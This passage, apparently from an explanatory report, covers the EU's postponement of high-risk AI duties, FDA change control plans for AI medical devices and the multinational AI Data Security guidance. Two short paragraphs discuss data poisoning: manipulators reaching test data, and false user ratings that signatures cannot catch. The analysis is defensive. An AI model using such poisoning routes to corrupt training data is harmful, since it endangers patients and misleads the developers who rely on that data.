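The duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into other products. AI in machinery will follow separate machinery rules, which the Commission must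 update to include the high-risk requirements.

### American rules and official guidance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes frequent retraining impractical. Since the end of 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

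The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks. The second part covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release updates. The guidance is not binding, and no manufacturer has to request a plan. But the law sets the conditions for using one, so a manufacturer that departs from its approved plan may need a new authorisation.

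A plan makes the manufacturer decide what counts as an acceptable update before it has a new model to sell. The plan protects against poisoning only if its tests use data that manipulators can't reach. If doctors' responses to the model have changed the recorded outcomes, an update could meet every target in the plan and still be worse for patients.

In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. It recommends tracking data provenance and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to detect unauthorised changes. These recommendations are not binding, though a customer could make them a condition of a contract.

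Hashes and signatures protect well against someone who alters files after the company has checked them. They don't protect against a false rating that a user submits through the normal button, because the company would sign and store it like any other.
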